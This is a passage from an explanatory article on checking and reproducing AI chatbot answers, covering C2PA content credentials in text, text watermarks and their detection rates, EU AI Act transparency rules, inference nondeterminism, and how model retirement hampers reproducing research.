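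Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard has three ways to attach a record to text, according to the documentation for a *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The record can go in a web page's code, in a comment block in a structured file, or in the text itself as invisible characters. Invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but not retyping or a screenshot. The standard reserves them for cases where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library. The standard also allows the record to be kept in a separate database, but then the reader has to find the right entry.

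C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the identity of the signer. If Ruiz signs an edited transcript herself, the record will correctly name her as the signer, but it won't show what the chatbot wrote. The AI company has to sign the transcript to show that. C2PA (2025) also stresses that Content Credentials do not verify whether the information in a record is true. Programmers can already add these records to text with free software, but no major chatbot seems to attach them to its written answers.

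### Text watermarks

AI companies have moved faster on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. In a typical scheme, a secret key makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. A detector with the same key checks whether a text contains more of those words than chance would produce.

Google's SynthID can mark text as well as images (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). OpenAI followed in October with a watermarking option for software developers, and planned to start marking ChatGPT's text in the European Union within weeks.

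The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Under this voluntary code, companies should watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and provide signed, timestamped metadata, according to the law firm Freshfields. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of that metadata. But the metadata only has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, which is much less than a reader needs to check a quoted answer.

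OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages when the company aims for false alarms on 1 percent of other texts. It catches only 17 percent if someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Suppose an editor checks 1,000 passages, of which 100 are watermarked ChatGPT text. The detector will flag about 80 of those and nine others, so about 90 percent of its alarms will be right. If people have edited the 100 passages that heavily, it will flag only 17 of them along with the nine others, and about 65 percent of its alarms will be right.

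Southern (2026) points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A bigger problem for citations is that a watermark has to survive small edits to be useful, so Ruiz could change one number in a long answer and the detector would probably still recognise the text as ChatGPT's. The watermark also wouldn't reveal her prompt. Most readers couldn't run the test anyway, because access to detection will start with researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

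### Privacy and the company's interests

To check a signed answer, readers need the prompt, which may include a client's medical history or an unpublished idea. Ruiz could publish only the prompt's hash, but someone could then hash thousands of likely questions until one matched. Guan recommends adding a long random number to the request, which helps as long as that number stays secret. Signing also prevents users from plausibly claiming that a leaked private conversation is fake.

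AI companies may have their own reasons not to sign answers. A signed answer would be strong evidence in a lawsuit over something the chatbot wrote, whereas a company can dispute a screenshot. This is a guess about motives, and companies also have reasons to sign. A company that signed every answer could expose invented screenshots by pointing out that they had no valid signature.

A company that signs its answers also has to protect its private key, and it has to keep its old public keys available for as long as people might want to check those answers.

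### Why the same model gives different answers

Making an answer repeatable starts with making the model's arithmetic consistent. Even with random sampling switched off, a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one and so round them differently, which can change the answer.

The order changes because of how the server divides the work among its processor cores. A busy server has enough requests to keep every core working on whole sums, but when there are few requests, the software may split one sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle.

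Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding from left to right gets 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. If one core adds the first pair while another adds the second, they get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

In 2025, Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling off. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore match word for word at most 8 percent of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the choice affected the text that followed.

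Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The engineers had not tried hard to make the improved version fast.

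A repeatable model also repeats its errors, which may make them harder to notice. If an ordinary chatbot gives different figures when asked the same question again, the reader has a reason to doubt them.

### What else has to stay the same

The same software can give a different answer on another machine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can change with the number and version of the graphics processors running the model. A writer who wants others to repeat an answer exactly has to record the hardware too.

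Repeating an AI answer requires the same version of the model. Companies give many models a dated version name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, while "GPT-4o" may refer to several versions over time. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compares the dated name to the lot number of a drug in a clinical study. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers about language technology and found an exact version in only 14 percent of mentions of closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service.

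Repeating an answer based on a web search also requires the saved search results. Captures of the cited pages may not be enough, because the model may have received only extracts from them, or other pages that it didn't cite. The writer would have to save the exact text the model received and supply it again. Users of public AI search engines usually can't see that text.

AI answers are easiest to repeat when the model has open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and keep a copy. With the weights, the full input, the settings and similar hardware, a reader could repeat an answer without the developer's permission. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights alongside the research paper. However, the largest models need expensive equipment, and an open model can't replace ChatGPT if the claim is about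 what ChatGPT told people.

### When companies retire a model

A dated version name lets readers rerun a model only while the company still offers that version. Dong and colleagues examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 72 percent of the papers had used at least one model that its maker had shut down or marked for retirement, and a third had used one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. These figures are approximate because many authors gave only a general name such as "GPT-4", and the researchers had to assign it a retirement date.

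Wolfrath and colleagues found that 42 percent of mentions of AI models in medical research were of a model that had been retired before publication or would be retired within two years after it.

| Model | Papers | Retired | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 63 | January 2024 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | September 2025 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 172 | October 2025 | 57 |
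| Claude 3 Opus | 70 | January 2026 | 9 |

A service can retire a model much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the service had withdrawn four of the study's eight models a month after the original measurements.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. This means a retired model could be brought back, but it doesn't give anyone access in the meantime. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but noted that people still needed access to the old models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's reason for not providing it, which is that the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it keeps running. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic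 acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies, and says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

Retiring a model doesn't make a published finding based on it false. If the authors saved their prompts and the model's answers, others can still look for mistakes in the analysis, but they can't try new prompts or check whether the model would usually have answered that way. Researchers can test a general claim about language models on a newer model, but they need GPT-3 to retest a claim about how GPT-3 behaved.

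Such studies are hard to repeat mainly for reasons other than model retirement. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), an attempt to reproduce software engineering studies, found mostly ordinary problems such as missing files, poor documentation and faulty code. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Authors can fix the ordinary problems themselves, and Dong and colleagues want them to plan for retirement too. Under their proposed checklist, authors would release the model's raw answers, name an open model that others can use instead, or state plainly that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly.
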